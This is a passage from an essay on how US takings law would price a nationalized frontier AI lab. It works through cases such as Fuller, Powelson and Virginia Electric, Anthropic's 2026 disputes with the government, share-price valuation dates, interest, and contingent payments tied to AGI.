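The method's largest weakness is that the programme could also affect the companies used for comparison. Other labs might rise in value because investors expected them to win contracts, or fall because they expected a rival with unlimited public money. Chipmakers would expect orders, which could raise their value too. In the example, comparable firms rose by 10%, and the court has to estimate how much they would have risen without the programme.

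| Effect of the programme on comparable firms | Their rise without it | Unaffected price | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | $1.10 trillion | $0.30 trillion |
| Raised them by 6 percentage points | 4% | $1.04 trillion | $0.36 trillion |
| Lowered them by 5 percentage points | 15% | $1.15 trillion | $0.25 trillion |

Each percentage point is worth $10 billion to one side or the other. The government would probably argue for the second row and the owners for the third.

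An expert could try to use companies that the programme barely affected, such as businesses that sell ordinary software. But the less a company has to do with frontier AI, the less useful its share price is for valuing a frontier lab. The Everglades owners ran into this problem. Their land was coastal mangrove forest, and most of southern Florida's remaining mangroves were inside the park. The trial judge excluded every sale inside the park after 1958, to keep out the project's effect, and then excluded the few mangrove sales outside it as too different. That left inland sawgrass, which sold for about $325 an acre. Most owners of small plots had paid between $1,000 and $3,500 an acre. As the Fifth Circuit noted, some of that difference might have come from the park, but the owners had no recent mangrove sales with which to challenge the government's figure. A judge who excluded every AI company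 that the programme might have affected could likewise leave a lab's owners without the evidence to challenge the government's valuation.

Government demand is also hard to separate from progress in AI. Suppose federally funded researchers find a way to halve the cost of training and publish it, making all the labs more valuable. Under the reasoning of the 1951 Court of Claims decision, the price should include that increase, because it comes from a general improvement in business and not from the government's need for this lab. If the programme gives the method only to the lab the government intends to take, the government has a good case for leaving the increase out. Many real events would fall between the two. For example, a lab might win a federal contract and use what it learned from the work to build a better commercial product.

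Experts could check the $0.3 trillion by adding up what the programme had plausibly contributed. If it had given the lab contracts worth $20 billion a year, and a quarter of that was profit, a buyer who paid 20 times yearly profit would value the contracts at $100 billion. The remaining $200 billion might come from speculation about the award, or from progress at this lab that its peers had not matched. Internal records of how the lab's models and sales had changed could help to settle which.

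The two sides would also argue about how to define the market, because Douglas counted only the government's activity in "the particular market". The government would define that market narrowly, as frontier labs, where its demand would be a large part of the total. The owners would prefer a broad market for AI services, in which a few federal contracts hardly matter.

If the experts could not agree on any estimate, the outcome might depend on which side had to prove the deduction. Cors received his full market price after the Court of Claims decided that nobody could measure the government's effect. But the court also believed the effect was tiny, so it did not have to decide what to do about one that was obviously large but impossible to measure. An AGI programme is more likely to raise that problem. Owners normally have to prove what their property is worth, so the government would argue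 that they should bear the uncertainty. The owners would answer that they had proved a market price, and that the government should prove the size of any discount it wanted.

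## Which earlier government favours and restrictions stay in the price?

Even without a takeover programme, an AI company's price depends partly on the government. Federal agencies buy the company's models, and export controls keep some of the best chips from its Chinese rivals. The government can also hurt a company, as it did to Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026. A court pricing Anthropic would have to decide which of these gains and losses to leave in the price.

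### A ranch, a river and four unbuilt dams

In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took 920 acres of an Arizona cattle ranch for a dam and reservoir. The ranchers owned 1,280 acres, but their cattle also grazed on 31,461 acres of federal land, under permits the government could revoke. By statute, the permits gave them no property right in that land. Still, a buyer would have paid more for the ranch because it came with access to that grazing land.

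The trial judge told the jury to award nothing for the permits themselves. But jurors could count what access to the federal land added to the ranch's value, allowing for the chance that the government would withdraw that access. The ranchers' witnesses valued the land at up to nearly $1 million, and the government's expert valued it at $136,500. The jury awarded $350,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned from earlier cases, including *Miller* and *Cors*, that the government may not have to pay for value it created, or for value it could have destroyed without using eminent domain. The government could have cancelled the permits without compensation, so it did not have to pay for what they added to the ranch's value.

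Rehnquist also relied on cases about rivers. The Twin City Power Company began buying land along the Savannah River in 1901, and Congress passed six Acts letting it build dams there, but the company never built one. In 1947 the government took about 4,700 acres of the company's land for a dam of its own. In *United States v. Twin City Power Co.* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that the company should get nothing for the land's value as a power site. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that this value came from the flow of the river, which the government can "grant or withhold as it chooses".

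Justice Harold Burton pointed out in dissent that federal control of the river stopped at the high-water mark and all the company's land lay above it. The company was asking only for what a buyer would pay for well-placed land. Congress adopted his view in 1970, when it required payment for this kind of riverside value in federal water projects, but it did not change the constitutional rule, which Rehnquist used three years later.

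The third case is the closest to an AI company's, because the owner wanted payment for a business that existed mainly in forecasts. W. V. N. Powelson, an engineer, had spent 18 years planning four hydroelectric dams in North Carolina. In 1936 the government began taking about 12,000 acres of his company's land for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The land had cost about $278,000, and he claimed $7.5 million. He assumed annual sales of 512.5 million kilowatt-hours at a profit of about a quarter of a cent each, or $1.3 million a year. The lower courts valued the land at about $976,000.

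Other people owned much of the land needed for Powelson's planned dams, and he could not realistically have bought it all. He argued that his company could have taken the rest, because North Carolina had given it the power of eminent domain. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Tennessee Valley Authority v. Powelson* (1943), Justice Douglas held that this power was a revocable privilege, not private property, and that a court must leave it out when setting the price. Without it, the chance of assembling the land was too remote to count, so the price could not include the forecast profits.

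Four justices dissented. Justice Robert Jackson objected that the majority was valuing the land as if North Carolina had withdrawn the power, when the state had shown no sign of doing so. He would have let the judge weigh how likely the state was to withdraw it.

### Where the principle has to stop

Taken literally, Rehnquist's principle would leave owners with very little compensation, because the government could have destroyed part of the value of almost anything by closing a road, raising a tax or banning a product. Justice Lewis Powell asked in his *Fuller* dissent whether the government could now underpay for a petrol station beside a federal highway, or a farm that drew water from a federal reservoir.

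Rehnquist agreed that the principle had limits. If the government takes a house near a post office, he wrote, the jury may count the convenience even though the government built the post office. He considered the ranchers' case different because they wanted to combine their land with public land into a private unit that nobody else could use. Powell answered that the ranch was valuable because of its location, and that the new reservoir would leave nearly all the grazing land untouched.

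Douglas had already set another limit in *Powelson*. The government cannot avoid paying for a property's value "merely because it could destroy that value by appropriate legislation or regulation". He also said the case would have raised different problems if Powelson had already assembled the land and built the project, because the government would then have been acquiring a business.

A workable reading is that the government need not pay for an owner's special access to something the government owns or controls, but must pay for the rest of the property's value, including value from public conditions that help everybody.

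If a lab ran a data centre on federal land under a revocable permit, the government could probably take the lab without paying for the benefit of the site, but it would still have to pay for the chips. A licence to release a new model is harder to fit into *Fuller*, although the government might be able to refuse that too, because the lab would be using it to sell its own product rather than to occupy public land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit for which growers had to give up their right to compensation. The lab's owners would have a good argument that the same reasoning covers a model licence, although AI models are more dangerous than raisins.

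It is less clear whether the price would include the value of expected federal contracts. The government can usually cancel them at its convenience, so it would compare them to the grazing permits. The owners would cite *Almota*, in which the grain company was paid for the likely renewal of its lease. But that lease was with a private railway, whereas here the government taking the company is also the customer.

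The answer should depend on what the contract gives the company. If a lab sells federal agencies the same service it sells everyone else, at the same price, the value comes mostly from its own product, and a buyer would pay for that business after allowing for the risk of cancellation. If the contract gives the lab exclusive use of government health records to train its models, the records look much more like the grazing land. For Anthropic, the direct sums have been small. Its main Pentagon agreement, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about one day's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

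Export controls on chips could be worth far more. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which slows some of the American labs' strongest rivals. Suppose a lab would be worth $1.0 trillion if the controls were sure to stay and $0.8 trillion without them. The government would say it created the extra $0.2 trillion and could remove it at any time. The owners would reply that the controls resemble the post office because they help every American lab and give none of them a private claim to public property.

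The owners should win that argument, but they should not get the full $1.0 trillion. If informed investors see a 30% chance that the government will lift the controls, they will pay about $0.94 trillion, and a court can award that. This is how Jackson wanted to treat Powelson's power to take land.

### A threat cannot lower the price

If the government didn't have to pay for increases it caused in a company's value, but could profit from decreases it caused, it would have a reason to talk down the price of any company it wanted to take. The main authority against letting it profit from those decreases is *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961).

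The power company owned a permanent right to flood 1,540 acres of a Virginia estate. Congress then authorized a federal dam whose reservoir would flood the same land. The estate's owner accepted one dollar from the government, apparently because a lake would improve the game preserve she was planning. The power company sought more, and the trial court awarded it $65,520, as if it owned the 1,540 acres outright. The government argued that the company's right was worth nothing.

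The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both figures. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the right was worth what the land would fetch for uses such as farming and timber, reduced in proportion to the chance that the company would never flood it. If the land was worth $60,000 for those uses and there was a one-in-four chance that the company would flood it, the right would be worth $15,000.

But once the government was going to flood the land itself, the company had no chance of doing so. Stewart therefore told the lower court to ignore any effect, up or down, that the prospect of the federal taking had on the right's value. He quoted a legal treatise that called it "manifestly unjust" for a public authority to depress property values with a threat and then pay the depressed price.

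Stewart required courts to exclude losses caused by the prospective taking once the government "was committed" to its project, which leaves open how to treat earlier losses. Suppose a lab is worth $1.0 trillion. A year of talk about nationalization reduces that to $0.8 trillion, then Congress authorizes the takeover and the value falls to $0.7 trillion. A court that counts losses only from the commitment date adds back $0.1 trillion, while one that follows the treatise adds back the full $0.3 trillion.

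The government could argue that losses from before the commitment date should stay in the price, because owners keep any gains from speculation before that date. But officials control both the threats and the date, so they could spend a year frightening investors and commit only when the price had fallen far enough. That seems a good reason to exclude losses from further back than gains, at least when the threats came from people with the power to carry them out.

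### Ordinary regulation stays in

A court would not add back every loss that the government caused. Justice Douglas wrote in *Powelson* that the possibility of new regulation counts so far as it affects a property's present value. In *Commodities Trading*, the wartime price ceiling on pepper lowered what the owner received. If a law makes every lab test its models for two months before releasing them, any buyer would pay less for a lab because they would have to obey it too.

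The purpose of a restriction can affect whether it stays in the price. In a 2009 case about land in the Everglades, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether zoning rules had unfairly reduced the owners' compensation. It required owners to show that the main purpose of a rule was to depress land values, or that officials had adopted it specifically to make a later taking cheaper. Few owners could meet that standard without internal government documents.

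This invented example shows what a lab's owners might gain by meeting it. Without any of the three measures, the lab would be worth $1.00 trillion.

| Measure | Effect on the market price | Would a court add it back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A testing law that applies to every lab | −$0.10 trillion | No |
| An export ban issued to push the lab into a sale | −$0.15 trillion | Yes |
| Fear of a takeover that Congress has authorized | −$0.05 trillion | Yes |

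The market price is $0.70 trillion, and the owners should receive $0.90 trillion. If they could not prove why the government had issued the export ban, they would receive $0.75 trillion. Anthropic's owners would face the same problem proving the reason for each measure that harmed the company in 2026.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it provide Claude without those limits.

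Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different statutes, with opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation broke the procurement law Hegseth had relied on.

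The other case, in the D.C. Circuit, concerned a designation under a 2018 supply-chain law. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The decision was 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it.

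The government's argument is strongest for its own purchases. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, so losing the Pentagon's business is an ordinary commercial risk that any buyer of Anthropic would count. The argument is weaker for the ban on contractors, because Hegseth was using public power to take away Anthropic's private customers. Lin noted that the procurement law didn't authorize him to order all defence contractors to stop working with a company.

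Shareholders would say that the government should not pay less because of its own illegal act. *Virginia Electric* does not quite establish this, because Stewart was dealing with losses caused by a coming takeover. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. That finding won the company its case, but it would hurt shareholders here because it suggests that officials meant to punish the company rather than buy it cheaply. In his post announcing the ban, Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Shareholders might do better to cite Rehnquist's statement in *Fuller* that just compensation rests partly on "basic equitable principles of fairness".

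The owners' strongest evidence of a step towards takeover is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. It would have forced Anthropic to serve the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms, but that is still far short of owning the company. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here", meaning close to a contract. The owners' case would be much stronger if he had offered to withdraw the designation in return for shares or board seats.

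The amount in dispute may be modest. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The company's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Revenue might have grown faster without the designation, but an expert would struggle to show by how much.

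A buyer would also allow for the chance that the courts would strike down the designation. If the designation would cost the company $40 billion if it lasted, and informed buyers thought it had a 25% chance of lasting, it would lower the price by about $10 billion. If the courts had permanently struck it down before the takeover, the price should already have recovered, and there would be little to add back.

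### The June export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that traced the order to Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question and had told the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells rival models.

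The controls seem to have ended by 26 October, when Anthropic published its share-offering documents. The documents listed the return of the controls as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

In a takeover case, the government would defend the order as a security measure that any owner of the models would have had to obey. The shareholders would reply that the order had singled out Anthropic. Anthropic said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability normal for a model that writes secure code.

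Unequal treatment would help the owners' case but not prove it, because the Commerce Department might have made a mistake or acted out of hostility. Two days after the announcement, Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic from its building "forever". A government planning to acquire the company would be unlikely to say that.

The direct loss from a short shutdown would have been small compared with the company's value. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue averaged about $0.9 billion a week, so three weeks without any revenue would have cost it about $2.7 billion, and the order covered only two of its models. If investors had cut its $965 billion valuation by 10%, about $97 billion, nearly all of that cut would have reflected fear of what the government might do next. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that he expected the two sides to settle within 48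 hours and then fight again in six weeks. A buyer who agreed with him would pay less, and a court would keep that discount in the price unless the owners could connect the order to a takeover.

The clearest evidence connecting the order to a planned acquisition would be an offer to lift the controls in return for shares. Such an offer is plausible, since in August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The owners would also look for memos discussing the order's effect on Anthropic's price, and for signs that officials planning an acquisition had helped to write the order. The government could respond with a security assessment that predated any such plan, or with similar orders against other labs.

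Even if the owners proved motive, they would still have to measure the loss. Anthropic had no public share price in February or June, so experts could not see how investors reacted day to day. Investors who bought at $83 in November had received the company's warnings about political retaliation, selective enforcement and new export controls. The price they paid therefore already included some discount for trouble with the government, but experts could not tell from it how much of that discount came from fear of a takeover.

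### Laws to pace frontier development

Some proposals would slow every leading lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training runs. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In early December this was still a proposal, so it could affect a company's price only through investors' expectations.

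The effect of a delay can be estimated from the earlier three-outcome example, in which the chance of AGI profits contributed $0.77 trillion to the company's value. At a 10% discount rate, a 90-day delay in those profits would reduce that contribution by about $18 billion if nothing else changed. Four such delays in a row would reduce it by about $70 billion. If investors thought there was a 30% chance that Congress would pass a law causing all four, they would take about $21 billion off the price today.

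The law might also raise a lab's value. Labs that no longer had to race each other could spend less on computing, and a leading lab might keep its lead for longer. But a foreign rival outside the law could catch up, which would lower the price. A court would not have to separate these effects if the company's shares traded publicly, because buyers would already have weighed them.

The government would argue that a pacing law was ordinary safety regulation, so the price should reflect any value the company lost because of it. Claiming that the law was meant to make the company cheaper would be more awkward for Anthropic's shareholders than for the owners of a lab that had opposed it, because Anthropic's own chief executive had asked for the law.

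They would all have a stronger case if Congress froze training for a year while it decided whether to nationalize the labs, or if one Act imposed the freeze and authorized the takeover. A power to block individual training runs would also be easier to abuse than a waiting period that applied to everybody. A court should be suspicious if officials blocked one lab's run a month before taking over the lab, without new evidence of danger.

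If the lab could resume training as soon as the government owned it, that would be especially strong evidence that the restriction was meant to lower the price. The government would pay for a company that could not build its next model and receive one that could. Justice Brewer made a similar objection about the tolls in *Monongahela*. But the exemption would not prove that motive by itself, because the government might honestly believe that it could run dangerous training more safely than a private company.

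Owners could also claim that a severe restriction was itself a taking, even if nobody planned a takeover. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) writes that a rule can count as a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of a property. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations the owner had relied on when investing, and how closely it resembled an ordinary seizure. Musser adds that governments sometimes owe nothing for emergency measures, and that states have extra latitude to protect public health.

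A claim over a pause on training new models would probably fail the first test, because the lab could still sell its existing models. A claim over a permanent ban might succeed under the second, especially if the company's price depended mostly on future models. If the owners won compensation for the ban and the government later took the whole company, the court would have to price the company with the ban in place, because adding the loss back would pay the owners for it twice.

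## On which day is the company priced, and what if its worth then changes?

A court has to start from the company's value on a particular day, even if it then excludes value created by the government's own programme or adds back value lost to the government's threats. This valuation date is normally the day the government takes the property. Moving it by a week hardly matters for farmland, but for a newly listed AI company it can matter more than anything else the experts dispute.

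### Two weeks of Anthropic's share price

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. ABC News reports that they opened at $111.50, which valued the whole company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they fell below $83 before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), a Reuters report. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they touched $73.85 that week and, citing CNBC, that they closed at $106.45 on 30 November.

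Anthropic's shares reached about $122 during trading on 3 December, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion. The shares closed that day at about $121, judging by the percentage change reported the next morning by the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

| Moment | Share price | Value at 18 billion shares |
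| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion |
| First trades, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Low, week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | about $121 | $2.18 trillion |

With roughly 18 billion fully diluted shares, each extra dollar in the share price adds about $18 billion to the compensation. The low and the 3 December close were less than two weeks apart, but the compensation would differ by about $850 billion depending on which was used.

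The valuation can depend even on the minute chosen. On 4 December the shares reached $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, 17 minutes after the market opened, which cut the company's market value by about $175 billion. The closing price that day is less certain. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026), an AI-written column, reports that the shares ended the day up 4.1%, or at about $126.

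Some of the rise may have come from funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index. Anthropic was due to join the index on 21 December, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). Those funds buy shares because they are in the index, regardless of the company's prospects, but the price they pay would count for the same reason a speculator's would.

A court would need a rule for choosing among a day's prices. Federal estate tax rules use the midpoint between the day's highest and lowest sale prices, and a court could do the same. If news of the takeover had already moved the share price, the court would instead need to estimate what the price would have been without that news.

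### When does the government take the property?

The leading case is Kirby Forest Industries v. United States (1984). In August 1978 the government sued to acquire about 2,200 acres of Kirby's Texas timberland for the Big Thicket National Preserve. Court-appointed commissioners valued the land at $2,331,202 as of March 1979, when their hearing began. The government did not pay until March 1982. Kirby asked for interest from 1978, arguing that the lawsuit had in effect taken its land by making it hard to sell or use.

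The Supreme Court unanimously held that the government owed no interest. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that under this slow procedure, the government takes the land on the day it pays, so the payment is not late. Before that day, the government can drop the case, and the owner can sell the land or cut the timber.

But the company was entitled to the land's value on the day of the taking, and the commissioners' figure was three years old. Marshall held that if the value had changed materially before payment, the owner could ask the trial court to reopen the award. The Court sent the case back so the company could try to prove such a change.

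Marshall also observed that a judgment under this procedure gives the government an "option to buy the property at the adjudicated price". Such an option is worth little when the property is a forest. Suppose, however, that a court set the price of an AI company at $1.5 trillion, the government had three months to pay, and the shares typically moved by 3% a day. By the standard formula for pricing stock options, the option would be worth about $140 billion, because the government could pay if the shares rose and abandon the purchase if they fell. The owner's right to reopen the award removes much of that advantage.

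The government can also take property first and argue about the price later. For land, the Declaration of Taking Act lets it deposit its own estimate with the court and become the owner the same day. The court then prices the land as of that day, and the government gains or loses from any later change in its value. That statute covers only land, so an Act to take over an AI company would need a similar provision. Congress would have good reason to include one, since staff and customers might leave during a three-year hearing.

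A taking can happen before the government files the paperwork for it. In *United States v. Dow* (1958), the government had occupied a strip of Texas land for a pipeline in 1943 but did not file its declaration of taking until 1946. The Supreme Court held that the taking occurred in 1943, so the compensation belonged to the person who owned the land then, not to Dow, who bought it in 1945. If federal officials took over a lab's offices and computers in March and the government acquired its shares in June, whichever side preferred the March price would cite *Dow*. The other side would reply that the government occupied the business in March but did not take the shares until June.

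### Interest while the owners wait

When the government takes first and pays later, it owes interest for the delay. The Supreme Court held in Seaboard Air Line Railway v. United States (1923) that this interest is part of just compensation, because payment years later is not the full equivalent of payment at the time of the taking. On $1.5 trillion, interest at 4% would be $60 billion a year. The government can stop interest on any part of the sum by depositing it for the owners, which gives it a reason to avoid an absurdly low first estimate.

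When the government takes land, the Declaration of Taking Act sets interest on late compensation at the yield on one-year Treasury securities, compounded annually. If the rate stayed at 4%, $1.5 trillion would grow to about $1.82 trillion in five years. Shareholders might argue that they would have earned 10% a year in the stock market, for a total of $2.42 trillion. Some federal courts have considered what a reasonably prudent investor would have earned, but that standard usually leads to the rate on safe securities such as bonds. An owner paid late would therefore receive roughly a lender's return, despite not having chosen to lend.

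### If AGI arrives a year after the taking

A court generally prices property using what buyers knew or could reasonably have found out on the valuation date, so later events don't change the compensation. Suppose the government takes a lab for $1.19 trillion, the price in the three-outcome example. Under this rule, the former owners would get nothing more if the lab built AGI a year later, and taxpayers would get no money back if it collapsed. For the same reason, the pepper company in *Commodities Trading* got nothing extra when its forecast came true.

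Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained the principle in a tax case, Ithaca Trust Co. v. United States (1929). A man had left his widow a life interest in his estate, with whatever remained at her death going to charity. His estate could deduct the value of the charities' share when calculating its tax, and that share was worth more the sooner she died. She died soon after him, but the Court still used her life expectancy on the day of his death. Holmes wrote that a value based on a forecast is "no less real at that time if later the prophecy turns out false".

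Letting only one side use hindsight would be expensive for the other. If courts raised the award to $7.7 trillion whenever AGI profits arrived, and otherwise left it at $1.19 trillion, the average award would be $1.84 trillion, about $650 billion more than the shares were worth. If only the government could reopen the award, the average would be $0.54 trillion. Letting both sides reopen it would bring the average back to $1.19 trillion, but the owners would still bear the risk of a company they no longer ran.

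The owners' best authority for looking past the valuation date is Sinclair Refining Co. v. Jenkins Petroleum Process Co. (1933). Jenkins sued Sinclair for breaking a promise to hand over a patent application for an improvement in oil refining, and wanted to see Sinclair's records of its use of the invention. Sinclair objected that only the value on the day of the breach mattered.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo let Jenkins see the records. He reasoned that an undeveloped patent might have sold for almost nothing on that day because buyers knew so little about it. By the time of the lawsuit, people had used the invention, and Cardozo called such experience "a book of wisdom that courts may not neglect".

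*Sinclair* was a breach-of-contract case, and the Court was deciding what evidence Jenkins could see, not how much it should receive. A government that lawfully takes over a lab and pays for it has not broken a promise. Cardozo also stressed that a new invention has no comparable sales to consult. Investors, however, trade Anthropic's shares all day. *Sinclair* should therefore be of little use to Anthropic's shareholders. It would be more useful to the owner of an AI unit inside a larger company, or of a new model that nobody outside the lab had tried.

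Later evidence can also show what was already true on the valuation date. Suppose a lab finishes training a model before the takeover and demonstrates three weeks afterward that the model is AGI. The demonstration is good evidence of what the government took, though the court would still have to ask what an informed buyer could have discovered about the model at the time of the takeover. If the breakthrough comes two years later, after the government has given the lab ten times as much computing power, the owners would have little claim to its value.

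In practice a judge would find it hard to ignore how things turned out. In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to US magistrate judges, told each of them one of three possible results on appeal, and asked which result had been the most likely. The judges tended to choose the one they had been told about. A judge who knew that AGI had arrived might likewise doubt that 10% had been a sensible estimate.

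### A government that waits for a crash

The government usually chooses the valuation date, because it chooses when to take the property. It could wait until investors have given up, as Schneier and Sanders propose. If a slump cut a lab's value from $1.5 trillion to $0.6 trillion and the government took it the following week, the owners would normally receive $0.6 trillion.

The owners would call this unfair, but the crash price already includes whatever chance of recovery investors can see. If that price is a reasonable estimate, owners who receive $0.6 trillion in cash are no worse off than if they had kept their shares. The timing hurts them only if investors have panicked and the shares are too cheap. To win on that ground, they would have to persuade a court to overrule the market, which they would oppose if the government argued that a high price was a bubble.

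The owners have a better complaint if the government knew something that investors did not. Suppose federal testers had examined an unreleased model and concluded that the lab was close to AGI, and officials took the lab during a slump before anyone else knew. The owners could argue that an informed buyer would have seen the test results and paid more. They would first have to obtain the results, which might be classified.

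A court could use an average price over a period instead of the price on one day, as the trial judge in *Aruba* did with 30 days of trading. Averaging helps if prices are fluctuating for no good reason, because no single day's price decides the award. It also makes it harder for either side to profit from a brief swing.

A 30-day average price works badly if the company's prospects have changed during that period. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $80 for 20 days, the lab then releases a much better model, and the shares trade at $120 for the next 10. The average is $93.33. On 18 billion shares, the owners would receive about $480 billion less than at the latest price. If the news had been bad, the government would overpay.

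A 30-day average wouldn't stop the government from exploiting low prices either, because it could wait for 30 days of them. An average over a year would be harder to exploit, but it could leave taxpayers paying for value that had vanished months earlier. Congress probably couldn't impose a long average, since under *Monongahela*, courts decide the measure of compensation. A judge could still use a short average as evidence of what the shares were worth on the valuation date, particularly in a company's first few weeks on the market.

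### Paying part of the price later

A contingent payment would avoid some of this guesswork. In the three-outcome example, the government could pay $420 billion now for everything except the possible AGI profits, and give the shareholders certificates that pay out only if those profits arrive. The profits would be worth $7.7 trillion today if they came. If the owners put the chance of that at 10% and the government puts it at 2%, the owners would value the certificates at $770 billion and the government would value them at $154 billion. If AGI never came, taxpayers would pay nothing on the certificates.

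Even a government would find it hard to pay these sums. If the profits came after ten years, as in the earlier example, the certificates would have to pay out $20 trillion, roughly four times what the federal government collected in 2025. The certificates would probably need a cap, or need to pay a share of each year's profits as they came in. A cap would make them worth less, so the government would owe more cash at the start.

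Companies use similar certificates in mergers. When the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its rival Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders an extra $9 per share if US regulators approved three drugs by set dates. Regulators approved two in time but the other 36 days late, on 5 February 2021, so the holders lost the whole payment, about $6.4 billion. Their trustee sued, alleging that Bristol-Myers had not made the effort it promised. The company denied it.

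A court probably could not make unwilling owners accept such certificates as full payment. In Vanhorne's Lessee v. Dorrance (1795), a dispute over a Pennsylvania law that compensated landowners with other land, Justice William Paterson told the jury that "No just compensation can be made except in money". That was a trial, not a Supreme Court decision, but *Horne*, the raisin case, supports the same conclusion. The growers had kept a right to share in whatever the government's raisin committee made from selling their raisins, and in one of the two years in dispute that share came to nothing. The Supreme Court held that the seizure was a taking even though the growers had kept this uncertain interest.

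The closest American precedent for paying compensation in securities is the creation of Conrail. In the 1970s Congress moved the lines of several bankrupt north-eastern railroads into this new company and gave the old companies Conrail securities in return. The Supreme Court let the plan proceed in 1974 because the owners could still sue for cash if the securities were worth less than the Constitution required. In 1976 Congress added "certificates of value" to cover any later shortfall in the securities' value. Penn Central, the largest of the railroads, settled its claim for about $2.1 billion in 1981, almost five years after handing over its lines.

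By that reasoning, AGI certificates might count towards compensation, but only at their value when the owners received them. To determine that value, a court would have to price the chance of AGI profits, which is the problem the certificates were meant to avoid. They make more sense as a settlement the owners can refuse.

Even willing owners should worry about the trigger, because after a takeover the government would decide what the lab charged. It could give the models to federal agencies for nothing, or stop selling them to the public, and the lab would report no profits however useful its work had become. Accountants could try to estimate what the agencies would have paid a private supplier, but they would have no price to compare if no private company sold anything as capable. If the government merged two labs, nobody could say with much confidence which had earned the money.

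Tying payment to a capability test could lead to disputes over whether the test had been passed. Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, wrote in 2009 that a payment of this kind often converts "today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome". Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A similar panel could decide when the certificates paid out, but the government would control the panel's access to the models and could save trillions of dollars if the panel found that the test had not been passed.

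The certificates could instead depend on something the government doesn't run, such as the combined market value of the leading labs still in private hands, which would be easy to check. But the former owners' payments would then depend on how well their old rivals did, and the takeover itself might raise or lower those rivals' value.

The owners would also depend on later Congresses to keep the bargain. In the 1980s, federal regulators made promises about accounting rules to buyers of failing savings banks, and Congress then changed the law. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking those promises in United States v. Winstar Corp. (1996). Certificate holders could therefore sue if Congress cancelled their payments, but their claim would be for breach of contract, and they might wait years for the money.

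## How have other countries priced the companies they nationalized?

Britain and France have nationalized whole companies under statutes that set how to price them. Owners challenged the price in court after Britain's takeovers of 1977 and 2008, and French legislators challenged the French formula in 1981. The courts gave lawmakers more freedom than the Fifth Amendment gives Congress, so a US court could reject some formulas they accepted.

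### A price from three years before the takeover

In 1977 Britain nationalized 31 aircraft and shipbuilding companies. Only one, a fairly small shipbuilder, had all its shares listed on the stock exchange.

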